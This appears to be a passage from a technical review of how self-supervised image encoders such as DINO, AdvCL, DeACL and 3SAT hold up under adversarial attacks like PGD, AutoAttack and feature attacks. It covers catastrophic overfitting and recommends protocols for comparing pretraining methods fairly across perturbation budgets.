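With linear probes, networks with higher ratios tended to lose more accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts this loss from D and M. It explained 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71) on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, R² fell to 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on CIFAR-100. The slopes for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks also changed sign, so higher ratios predicted smaller losses. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets the head keep its predictions stable when the features shift.

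The evidence for the direction ratio, D, is weaker than these figures suggest. The main paper cites the linear-probe values as evidence about D, but they come from regressions on both ratios. D alone gives an R² of about 0.50 on CIFAR-10, 0.41 on CIFAR-100 and 0.30 on ImageNet, calculated from the published table. With only eight encoders, two random predictors would give an R² of 0.29 on average. They would reach the two-ratio R² of 0.56 on ImageNet about 13% of the time, but the 0.85 on CIFAR-100 less than 1% of the time.

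The magnitude ratio also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by ten makes M ten times as large without changing any prediction. D doesn't depend on the scale, but adding the same constant to every logit changes D, again without changing any prediction. So neither ratio measures robustness on its own. The paper's table caption labels ratios above 1.5 "backbone dominant", which would make the encoder responsible, but the text attributes them to instability in the head. The formula fits the second reading better.

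Çağatan and colleagues warn that the patterns are specific to FGSM, because attacks with more steps may exploit the encoder differently. They illustrate the effect of D with SwAV, which lost 79% of its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM, and SimCLR, which lost 58%. In their 20-step PGD results at the same budget of 0.25/255, the losses are 78% and 74%, so the gap that D was meant to explain shrinks from 21 percentage points to 4.

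### Does robustness on ImageNet carry over to other datasets?

Çağatan and colleagues also compared each encoder's loss of accuracy on ImageNet with its average loss on other datasets, separately for tailored and universal attacks. The table gives the correlations across the eight encoders. Pearson's coefficient uses the sizes of the losses, and Spearman's uses only their order.

| Attacks | Head | Pearson | Spearman |
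|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Tailored | Fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Universal | Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Universal | Fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.88 |

With linear probes, an encoder's weakness on ImageNet is a good guide to its weakness elsewhere, which makes sense because only the head changes. After fine-tuning, this relationship remains for universal attacks but almost disappears for tailored ones. Fine-tuning also reduced the average loss from 60% to 49% for tailored attacks and from 49% to 43% for universal ones.

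Çağatan and colleagues conclude that weakness to tailored attacks depends more on fine-tuning than on the pretrained features. Eight encoders are too few to be sure, because the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.36 runs from about −0.5 to 0.85 and so includes a strong relationship. The copied FGSM and PGD rows in the supplement's fine-tuning tables may also have affected the averages. Still, the result fits the pattern across studies at a budget of 1/255, where a supervised transformer was much more robust than MoCo v3 with linear probes but less robust after fine-tuning.

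### Attacking the features alone

An attack can also leave the head out and simply push the features as far as possible from where they were. Kowalczuk and colleagues write the objective as

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An attack that maximizes the distance between the encoder's embeddings of the clean and perturbed images needs neither labels nor a head, so one set of adversarial images can be used for every task that relies on the encoder. The search has to start from a random point because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, where there is no gradient to follow.

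When an attack that maximizes the change in an encoder's features finds an image within the budget that changes the prediction, that image is an adversarial example. But resisting the attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the largest change in the features may not be the most harmful one. Suppose an encoder has two features and the classification head uses only the first. Within the budget, an attacker can shift the first feature by 3 or the second by 10, and a shift of 2 in the first causes an error. The feature attack shifts the second feature and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas PGD through the head shifts the first and succeeds.

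Kowalczuk and colleagues found a case like this when they ran both attacks at 8/255 on a standard DINO encoder and on a version fine-tuned with a defence called DeACL. DeACL trains the encoder to keep its original features on clean images and to give nearly the same features to images altered by a feature attack. The table gives the accuracy (%) of linear probes.

| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | PGD through the head |
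|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 91 | 73 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 72 | 55 | 3 |
| STL10 | Standard | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| STL10 | DeACL | 97 | 83 | 23 |

On CIFAR-10, a network whose robust accuracy is at most 2% still scored 73% under the feature attack. The feature attack was also too weak in segmentation on the Pascal VOC dataset, where it lowered DeACL's score from 0.51 to 0.30, while an attack on the segmentation output lowered it to 0.02.

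STL10 is a partial exception. Its images come from ImageNet, which Kowalczuk and colleagues also used for the DeACL fine-tuning. They suspect that the defence works against PGD only when the fine-tuning and test datasets match. The perturbation budget may matter too, since the fine-tuning used 4/255 and the tests used 8/255.

Mehlman and Narayanan found contrastive features more resistant to attack than supervised ones. But features that move less under attack don't necessarily give higher accuracy once a classifier is added.

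### Eighteen encoders under both attacks

A feature attack can measure the change in angle instead of distance. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, minimise

cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ )

where μ is the average feature vector over a set of images. Some encoders' features all lie on one side of the origin, and without subtracting μ, even unrelated images could have similar directions. The clean image again gives no gradient, because the cosine is already at its maximum of 1. The printed algorithm starts there anyway, so it needs rounding errors or a small random change to get moving.

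The attack takes 50 steps of 0.0004 on the 0 to 1 scale, with a budget of 8/255. If each step moves a pixel by 0.0004, the steps add up to at most 5.1/255, so the attack can't use the whole budget. Pulfer and colleagues instead compare attacks at a fixed average distortion, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 grey levels per pixel value.

The linear heads were trained on ImageNet, and the attacked images came from Imagenette, a subset with ten easily recognised classes. Subtracting the average made little difference for DINOv2's base model, whose accuracy fell from 90.5% to 0.2% with it and 0.4% without it. It made slightly more difference for MAE, which kept 6.2% with it and 9.2% without it. The supplement to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* compares the feature attack with one through the head on 18 encoders. The table shows accuracy (%) for five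 of them, including I-JEPA, the JEPA method for still images.

| Encoder | Attack through the head | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| DINO, base | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| MAE, base | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| MAE, large | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| I-JEPA, huge | 5.2 | 25.2 |

I-JEPA seems far more robust than DINOv2 under the feature attack. But when the attack goes through the classifier head, all 18 encoders keep between 3.1% and 6.0%, and I-JEPA leads by less than one point. So the feature attack mostly shows which encoders are hard to attack in that particular way.

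For DINOv2, the feature attack is stronger than the attack through the head, although the latter has access to both the encoder and the head. An ideal attack through the head would do at least as well, so this one must have missed some vulnerable images. The reason may be its loss. For classification, Pulfer and colleagues use the difference between two class probabilities, which hardly changes when the network is very confident, much like cross-entropy with large logits. For each encoder, the lower of the two scores is the tighter upper bound on robustness.

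Accuracy under attack also depends on which features the attack targets. A vision transformer outputs one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector, the class token. On Pascal VOC, DINOv2's small model kept 7.9% classification accuracy when the attack targeted the class token and 0.1% when it targeted the patches. When the attack targeted the segmentation head, classification accuracy was 40.6%, so adversarial images made for one head can be much less harmful to another.

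### Frozen encoders without a known head

Image retrieval tests the encoder without a trained head, because the system compares feature vectors directly. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small frozen DINOv2 model at a budget of 3/255, using 50 steps of 0.24/255, enough to cover four times the budget. An attack on the features reduced the retrieval score (mean average precision) from 84.46% to 0.46%. PGD through a classification head reduced accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00%. At this budget, the encoder's own features are fragile enough to explain the failure without reference to the head.

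Other recent attacks also assume the attacker knows the encoder but not the head. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) moves an image's features towards those of a chosen "threat image" instead of just away from the original, and reports success against ten self-supervised methods. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) found that attacking a frozen encoder's raw features was less effective than attacking through a substitute head.

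If the defender fine-tunes the encoder, the attacker no longer has the exact weights. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) lists surviving fine-tuning among the attacker's goals. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made on the original encoders still worked after full fine-tuning and after LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy (%) on Imagenette under the feature attack.

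| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

MSN is a self-supervised method that matches the features of masked and unmasked views. Adversarial images made through the original head gave similar results, with 5% to 6% accuracy after LoRA and 76% to 92% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder enough to make most of the old adversarial images harmless. But an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can run PGD on the new network, and accuracy under that attack could be far lower than 92%.

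## Do the attack settings matter as much for encoders trained to resist attack?

The number of PGD steps matters much less for robustly pretrained encoders, but the choice of attack still matters a lot. On one such encoder, AdvCL, raising PGD from 20 to 100 steps at a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 50.5% to 50.0%, whereas AutoAttack lowered it to 42.6%. Some networks trained against one-step attacks are an exception, keeping high accuracy under FGSM but losing almost all of it under ten steps of PGD.

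### Adversarial pretraining without labels

In supervised adversarial training, PGD alters each training image to raise the classification loss, and the network then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Self-supervised pretraining has no labels, so the attack has to raise the pretraining loss instead. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, write the objective as

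min over θ of E[ max ℓ(x + δ, x; θ) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where θ is the encoder's weights, E is the average over training images and ℓ is a loss that compares the altered image with the original. In a contrastive method, the loss for a view with features z₁, whose partner view has features z₂, is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z₁, z₂)/t) / Σₖ exp(sim(z₁, zₖ)/t) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, t is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. Raising this loss moves an image's features away from those of its partner and towards those of other images. The encoder then learns to keep the partners' features close despite the attack. Most of these methods train with five PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images.

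Two methods introduced this approach in 2020. RoCL, from *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, matches one view of an image with an attacked version of another. ACL, from *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, adds adversarial views to SimCLR and keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, because sharing them made the features worse.

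The inner attack doesn't need negatives. Gowal, Huang and colleagues built BYORL on BYOL in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (2021). Their attack takes 40 steps and lowers the cosine similarity between the student's prediction and the teacher's output. They also considered making the student's clean and attacked outputs agree directly, but this increased the risk of collapse, since collapsed features don't change under attack.

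RoCL and ACL perturb random crops, but a real attacker perturbs the whole image. Fan and colleagues' AdvCL adds the perturbed whole image as a third view. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD to 50.2%, compared with 42.5% when they perturbed both crops. AdvCL also uses a view containing only the image's fine detail, and trains the encoder to sort attacked images into clusters that stand in for classes.

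DeACL, from *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022), splits the work into two stages. The first trains an ordinary self-supervised teacher T. The second trains a student S to minimise

−cos( T(x), S(x) ) − β cos( S(x), S(x_adv) )

The first term preserves the clean features, the second protects them against the attacked image x_adv, and the constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Only the second stage needs adversarial examples, so training takes much less computation than in earlier contrastive methods, which ran adversarial training for about 1,000 epochs.

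In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) argue that a student shouldn't copy its teacher too closely, because a standard teacher's features aren't robust. They apply half of the loss after the teacher's projection head, which gives the student's features more freedom. With a large convolutional network on CIFAR-100, *ProFeAT* reached 61.1% clean accuracy, compared with 52.9% for DeACL.

*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) returned to single-stage training. It combined BYOL's usual loss on augmented views with an adversarial loss on the original image, and raised the weight of the adversarial loss from zero as training progressed. Without this schedule, training collapsed, because an image and its attacked copy are so alike that matching them is too easy.

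Other recent work hardens an existing encoder instead of pretraining a new one. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) does this for DINOv2, using PGD attacks on its features. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (February 2026) fine-tunes two public encoders on labelled adversarial examples and combines them with a third encoder trained on clean images. This method defends against attackers who have the public encoders but not the tuned ones, so its scores aren't comparable with accuracy under white-box PGD.

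### What happens as the budget and steps increase

Fan and colleagues varied both settings on CIFAR-10, using linear heads on frozen ResNet-18 encoders and budgets up to 32/255. AdvCL, with a head trained on adversarial examples, kept 67.1% accuracy at a budget below 8/255, 52.0% at 8/255, and 36.1%, 24.6% and 17.0% at successively larger budgets. RoCL, with a head trained on clean images, kept 60.1%, 39.6%, 20.4%, 9.8% and 4.4% at the same budgets.

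The gap between the two is 7 points at the smallest of these budgets, almost 16 in the middle and under 13 at the largest. This is the same ceiling and floor effect that standard encoders show, but over a much wider range of budgets. The order stays the same throughout. (Part of the gap comes from the heads. With clean-trained heads on both encoders, AdvCL's lead at 8/255 is 10.9 points instead of 12.4.)

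The table shows the results at 8/255 as the number of steps increases. The middle column is for a number of steps between 20 and 100.

| Encoder and head | 20 steps | Intermediate | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL, head trained on adversarial examples | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| AdvCL, head trained on clean images | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RoCL, head trained on clean images | 39.6 | 38.2 | 38.0 |

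The curves are nearly flat from 20 steps onwards. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps fools AdvCL on only 1% of the images it still classified correctly after 20 steps, and RoCL on 4%. The results on CIFAR-100 are similar, with AdvCL's accuracy falling from 27.7% to 27.6% and RoCL's from 18.8% to 18.2%.

Standard encoders behave very differently. The ResNet-50s that Çağatan and colleagues tested had near-zero accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, and extra steps fooled them on many of the images they still classified correctly. Budgets on large and small images aren't directly comparable, but the contrast also holds on small images. Addepalli and colleagues found that a network with standard training had zero accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, even when they trained its linear head on adversarial examples.

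Few-step PGD works better on robust encoders because adversarial training makes the loss closer to linear within the budget, leaving later steps little to correct. Training does this by repeatedly lowering the highest loss that PGD can find near each image, which flattens steep slopes and removes peaks. Step size should matter less for the same reason, as long as the steps can reach the edge of the budget.

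Pretraining a self-supervised encoder smooths the pretraining loss, but the evaluator attacks the cross-entropy loss of a head added later. That cross-entropy loss may not be as smooth.

### PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255

Addepalli and colleagues compiled results for linear probes under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 and the gap between the two attacks in percentage points. TRADES is a supervised adversarial training method, AP-DPE combines older pretext tasks such as solving jigsaws, and DynACL++ is a successor to ACL that gradually weakens the augmentations during training.

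| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | | | | |
| Supervised (TRADES) | 49.35 | 47.60 | 1.75 | 3.08 |
| AP-DPE | 18.22 | 16.07 | 2.15 | 2.06 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 23.38 | 16.16 | 10.13 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 39.13 | 3.74 | 4.64 |
| AdvCL | 50.45 | 42.57 | 7.88 | 7.89 |
| DeACL, original result | 53.95 | 45.31 | 8.64 | 10.40 |
| DeACL, retrained with ProFeAT's teacher | 52.97 | 48.15 | 4.82 | 9.01 |
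| ProFeAT | 49.55 | 47.02 | 2.53 | 5.34 |
| **WideResNet-34-10** | | | | |
| Supervised (TRADES) | 54.29 | 51.59 | 2.70 | 3.14 |
| DynACL++ | 48.28 | 45.50 | 2.78 | 2.84 |
| DeACL | 57.09 | 48.85 | 8.24 | 8.84 |
| ProFeAT | 54.50 | 51.95 | 2.55 | 5.15 |

Fan and colleagues give RoCL's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 as 28.38% instead of 23.38%. All the other RoCL figures in the two papers match, so one of the two scores is probably a typing error. Even with the higher score, RoCL's gap is 11 points, the largest in the table.

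These gaps are big enough to change rankings. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, DeACL scores 2.6 points higher than ProFeAT under PGD but 3.1 points lower under AutoAttack. The scores are averages over three training runs that differed by only about 0.2 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The order also reverses on CIFAR-100 with both networks, but not on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where DeACL leads under both attacks.

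The comparison with supervised training depends just as much on the attack. In Fan and colleagues' tests with clean-trained linear heads, AdvCL beat a supervised adversarially trained network by 6.1 points under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack it led by only 0.35 points, less than the difference expected from chance alone with 10,000 test images.

More PGD steps wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because AdvCL's accuracy had levelled off at 50.0% after 100 steps, more than seven points above its AutoAttack score. Fan and colleagues ran their two sweeps partly to check for misleading gradients, and AdvCL passed, since its accuracy kept falling as the budget grew and didn't rise with extra steps. Yet the 100-step attack missed harmful changes to about 15% of the images that AdvCL still classified correctly.

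Addepalli and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign of a convoluted loss surface and gradient masking, and advise against using PGD-20 to compare defences. The cross-entropy loss may also contribute, since a linear head trained only on clean images may give plain PGD poor directions.

When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder and head together on labelled adversarial examples, the gap on CIFAR-10 was between 3.0 and 3.7 points for all five kinds of pretraining, including RoCL. The methods' AutoAttack scores also moved closer together, ranging from 46.2% for supervised pretraining to 49.8% for AdvCL. Fine-tuning changes both the encoder and the head, so these results don't show which of them had caused the larger gaps.

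DeACL doesn't always work this well. When Kowalczuk and colleagues applied it to a DINO encoder, PGD through the head reduced its accuracy to almost zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Self-supervised and supervised adversarial training

With a frozen encoder and a linear head trained on clean images, the best self-supervised methods now perform about as well as supervised adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, ProFeAT is slightly ahead of TRADES on the WideResNet (52.0% against 51.6% on CIFAR-10, and 26.8% against 25.7% on CIFAR-100) and about half a percentage point behind on the ResNet-18.

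Fang and colleagues report a much larger advantage for 3SAT, but only after fine-tuning with labels. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results (%) for ResNet-18.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 3SAT, linear head trained on clean images | 89.14 | 49.73 |
| 3SAT, linear head trained on adversarial examples | 88.23 | 54.81 |
| 3SAT, encoder and head fine-tuned on adversarial examples | 93.55 | 66.79 |
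| Best earlier self-supervised method, fine-tuned the same way | 82.14 | 50.60 |
| Best supervised adversarial training | 84.59 | 55.54 |

The 11-point lead over supervised training comes from the fine-tuned network, so it is evidence that self-supervised pretraining is a good starting point for supervised adversarial training. It doesn't show that labels are unnecessary. 3SAT does seem to need few of them, since the fine-tuned network still scored 52.3% with 1% of the labels.

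The 66.79% calls for caution because Fang and colleagues give no PGD scores and don't state the budget of their AutoAttack evaluation. Their figures for the earlier method DynACL are identical to those in Addepalli and colleagues' table, which are for 8/255. If they attacked 3SAT with a smaller budget, the comparison would favour 3SAT. The gain from fine-tuning the whole network instead of just the head was also unusually large, at 12 points for 3SAT compared with less than 5 for the best earlier method. Fang and colleagues have released their code, so another group could run AutoAttack at 8/255 and add PGD with several different numbers of steps.

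3SAT's scores with a frozen encoder are easier to believe, because they are close to those of other strong networks. Its linear probes score 49.7% on CIFAR-10 and 28.0% on CIFAR-100. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists 50.5% and 26.9% for a ResNet-18 with supervised PGD training and averaged weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD makes adversarial training slow, so many researchers have tried training with FGSM instead. This can work for a while, but the network can then suddenly lose nearly all its accuracy under attacks with more steps, even though it still resists FGSM. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting.

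Pan recorded such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. Over 100 training batches during the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Before the collapse, FGSM and PGD moved images in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Afterwards the similarity was 0.00, so FGSM was no longer finding harmful changes and the network was in effect training on clean images.

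Some multi-step attacks also miss the problem. After the collapse, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Starting from the clean image, these steps add up to at most 6/255, less than the 8/255 budget. In one of Pan's other runs, accuracy on the validation images stayed high under PGD-10 although the network had lost its robustness on the test images. An evaluator who doesn't know how a network was trained therefore shouldn't rely on a single short attack.

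Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes as the network collapses. Moving the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent values to their collapsed state changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD-10. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets features shared between classes. These accounts describe different aspects of the collapse and could all be right.

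Two well-known remedies date from 2020. Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point within the budget, which can prevent the collapse, according to *SORA*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the network's gradients at the clean image and at a random point nearby. This makes the loss less likely to curve in a way that causes FGSM to fail. In the benchmark results that Pan cites, GradAlign was more dependable on CIFAR-10, averaging 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, compared with 43.1% and 5.3 points for random starts.

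To prevent catastrophic overfitting, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images drops by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. LIET, a competing fast method, scored 1.3 points higher than Pan's networks under 50-step PGD but half a point lower under AutoAttack. So a long PGD attack and AutoAttack can give different rankings, even among supervised networks without catastrophic overfitting.

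The self-supervised methods above mostly avoid the danger by using several attack steps in training, though two may be enough. When Addepalli and colleagues cut ProFeAT's training attack from five steps to two on CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 26.9% to 26.2%.

### Fast fine-tuning of pretrained networks

Catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem when training starts from a robust network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned transformers that had already had supervised adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. They fine-tuned them on smaller datasets with either FGSM or seven-step PGD, and compared training all the weights with training only the linear head, only the bias terms (BitFit), or small added layers called adapters.

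The table shows their results for a Swin transformer on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. The last two columns give accuracy (%) under PGD-10, first after PGD training and then after FGSM training. The budget is the same for training and testing.

| Weights trained | Overfitting with FGSM begins at | 8/255, PGD then FGSM | 16/255, PGD then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12/255 | 50.42, 50.13 | 34.45, 24.45 |
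| Adapters | 16/255 | 57.78, 56.86 | 37.14, 26.87 |
| Bias terms | 24/255 | 57.42, 55.50 | 35.36, 24.14 |
| Linear head | None up to 32/255 | 53.43, 52.30 | 31.07, 27.23 |

At 8/255, FGSM training loses at most two points with any of the four options, and no network overfits. But when Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at this budget, it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. The fewer weights they trained, the larger the budget at which fine-tuning stayed stable. They suggest that training fewer weights limits how far the features can change. A linear head on a frozen encoder can do little to curve the loss surface in the way that makes FGSM fail.

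The accuracies come from the best epoch of each run, so they don't include any accuracy a network lost after it began to overfit. A weak training attack can also lower accuracy when the network doesn't overfit. At 16/255, training only the bias terms with FGSM was stable, but the network was 11 points less accurate than with PGD training. Zhao and Bagchi found that, as the budget grows, the changes FGSM and PGD make to an image become less alike and FGSM becomes the weaker attack.

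Across five datasets, fine-tuning the Swin transformer with FGSM took a quarter of the time needed with PGD, and PGD-10 accuracy was 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. The two methods also performed similarly under AutoAttack on the two datasets tested, Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers, where the average difference was at most 0.5 points. PGD-10 overstated robustness by six to seven points on Stanford Dogs at 8/255, but by about the same amount for both methods, so it still compared them correctly.

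It is unknown whether these thresholds apply to self-supervised encoders, because the study's pretrained networks all had supervised adversarial training. Standard encoders such as DINOv2 lack the robust starting point that seems to keep FGSM stable, so fine-tuning one with FGSM could behave more like training from scratch.

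## How should pretraining methods be compared under attack?

A fair comparison varies only the pretraining method. It measures each encoder's accuracy at several perturbation budgets, strengthening the attack at each budget until accuracy stops falling. This can take tens of millions of gradient computations per encoder. A smaller study can still support useful claims, though usually not a ranking of the methods.

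### Keeping everything else the same

The most controlled design is to pretrain every encoder from scratch with the same architecture, images, augmentations and training length, and to repeat each run, as Gupta and colleagues did on CIFAR. Few groups can afford this on ImageNet, so most download published encoders, which they can still match on architecture and training set. No published encoder matches DINOv2 on both, so a result for DINOv2 applies to that released model, not to self-distillation in general.

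The researcher should train all the heads with the same recipe, because published heads may differ in the scale of their logits or in a normalisation layer, and either can change accuracy under PGD. Fine-tuning can reverse a ranking found with linear probes, so a study that ranks pretraining methods needs results from both. The researcher should test every encoder on the same images and record which ones each encoder classified correctly, so that a paired statistical test is possible later.

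### Several budgets instead of one

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) ran 15 attacks on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They found that which of two networks is more robust can depend on the budget or the number of steps. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Its many-step attack is essentially PGD without a random start. The last column gives the smallest change that fooled the network, as a median over all test images.

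| Network | One step, accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Many steps, accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Many steps, median smallest change (/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 60.9 | 56.8 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.0 | 48.3 | 7.7 |
| Training with a provable guarantee | 36.6 | 34.3 | 4.1 |
| Ensemble with random noise | 29.0 | 23.5 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 56.0 | 12.2 | 2.0 |

The ranking of defenses can change with the number of attack steps and the perturbation budget. The diversity ensemble ties with the PGD-trained network under a one-step attack but falls 36 points behind under a many-step attack. The network with a provable guarantee beats the noisy ensemble by 11 points at 8/255, but the noisy ensemble has the larger median perturbation, so their robustness curves must cross between 8/255 and that median. TRADES is ahead of PGD training at about 13/255 and behind it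 at about 38/255.

Dong and colleagues recommend publishing two curves, one of accuracy against the perturbation budget and one of accuracy against the number of steps or queries. The first reflects the network's robustness, provided the attack is strong enough. The second can mislead, because they count a network as more resistant if its accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps rather than ten, even though its robust accuracy is zero in both cases. For comparing encoders, the second curve is mainly useful for showing whether the attack has converged.

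The perturbation budgets should cover the range where accuracy is well below clean accuracy but well above zero. A trial run on a few hundred images is enough to find this range. For standard ResNet-50s on ImageNet, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6/255 would be a sensible set. Robustly pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 need budgets of several grey levels.

### Strengthening the attack

At each budget, a researcher could proceed as follows:

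1. Take about 1,000 images and try several step sizes, for example ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and 2ε. Choose the most damaging one for each encoder separately. Using one step size for all of them looks even-handed, but it may suit some encoders better than others.
2. Run PGD for 100 steps, save every success, and note the accuracy after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. With a fixed step size, one run gives all these results. If accuracy is still falling, double the number of steps.
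3. Restart from random points, and add restarts until they stop finding new errors.
4. Run AutoAttack, which adds other losses and a black-box attack, at the same budget.
5. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack at that budget.

An attack that succeeds on an image at one budget should also count as a success at every larger budget. Otherwise, measured accuracy can rise with the budget, as it did on CIFAR-10 when Çağatan and colleagues raised the FGSM budget. The usual checks for failed attacks should come before this step, because such a rise is a warning sign that the step would hide.

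Step 5 works only if all the attacks have the same budget. Çağatan and colleagues ran the black-box Square Attack on their ResNet-50s and found 4.2% accuracy for SimCLR, 3.2% for MoCo v3 and 0.9% for the supervised network. SimCLR did much better under this attack than under PGD. But they don't state the attack's budget, so these results can't be combined with the PGD ones.

### The same attack in different software

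Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, using six software libraries and the original code. For each image, they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found. Together these changes give the lowest known robustness curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. They then scored each implementation by its optimality:

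(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy, A is the area under the implementation's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the lowest known curve. An implementation scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀.

For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library but only 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. Two papers could therefore both report "Auto-PGD" at the same budget but use attacks of very different strength.

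Another gap is partly due to the benchmark's rules. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in the ART library. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points and the original from one. Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes through the network per image, and ART's version reached that limit before trying the smaller perturbation budgets. With unlimited computation and a single perturbation budget, the extra starts might have helped.

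Simple attacks can do well with enough steps. In the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9%, its best plain many-step version 94.6%, and targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%. On ImageNet, the many-step version scored 98% and targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%. However, most of the nine networks had some defence, so the gaps may differ for standard encoders. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several.

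### The budget that halves accuracy

Because a full curve is hard to quote in an abstract, a paper can report the half-accuracy radius, the budget at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. This summary depends less on the choice of budget than accuracy at a single budget does.

The published ResNet-50 results allow a rough estimate. MoCo v3 has 74.57% clean accuracy, and half of that is 37.29%. Under 20-step PGD it keeps 42.39% at 0.25/255 and 1.06% at 1/255. A straight line between those two points crosses 37.29% at

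0.25 + 0.75 × (42.39 − 37.29) / (42.39 − 1.06) ≈ 0.34

so the radius is about 0.34/255. DINO is already below half its clean accuracy at 0.25/255, so its line runs from the clean image to that point and gives about 0.19/255. The table shows the same calculation for all eight encoders, using the accuracies that Çağatan and colleagues report.

| Encoder | Half of clean accuracy (%) | Half-accuracy radius (/255) |
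|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 35.6 | 0.37 |
| Barlow Twins | 35.6 | 0.37 |
| MoCo v3 | 37.3 | 0.34 |
| BYOL | 37.3 | 0.30 |
| Supervised | 38.1 | 0.23 |
| SimCLR | 34.5 | 0.20 |
| SwAV | 37.6 | 0.19 |
| DINO | 37.6 | 0.19 |

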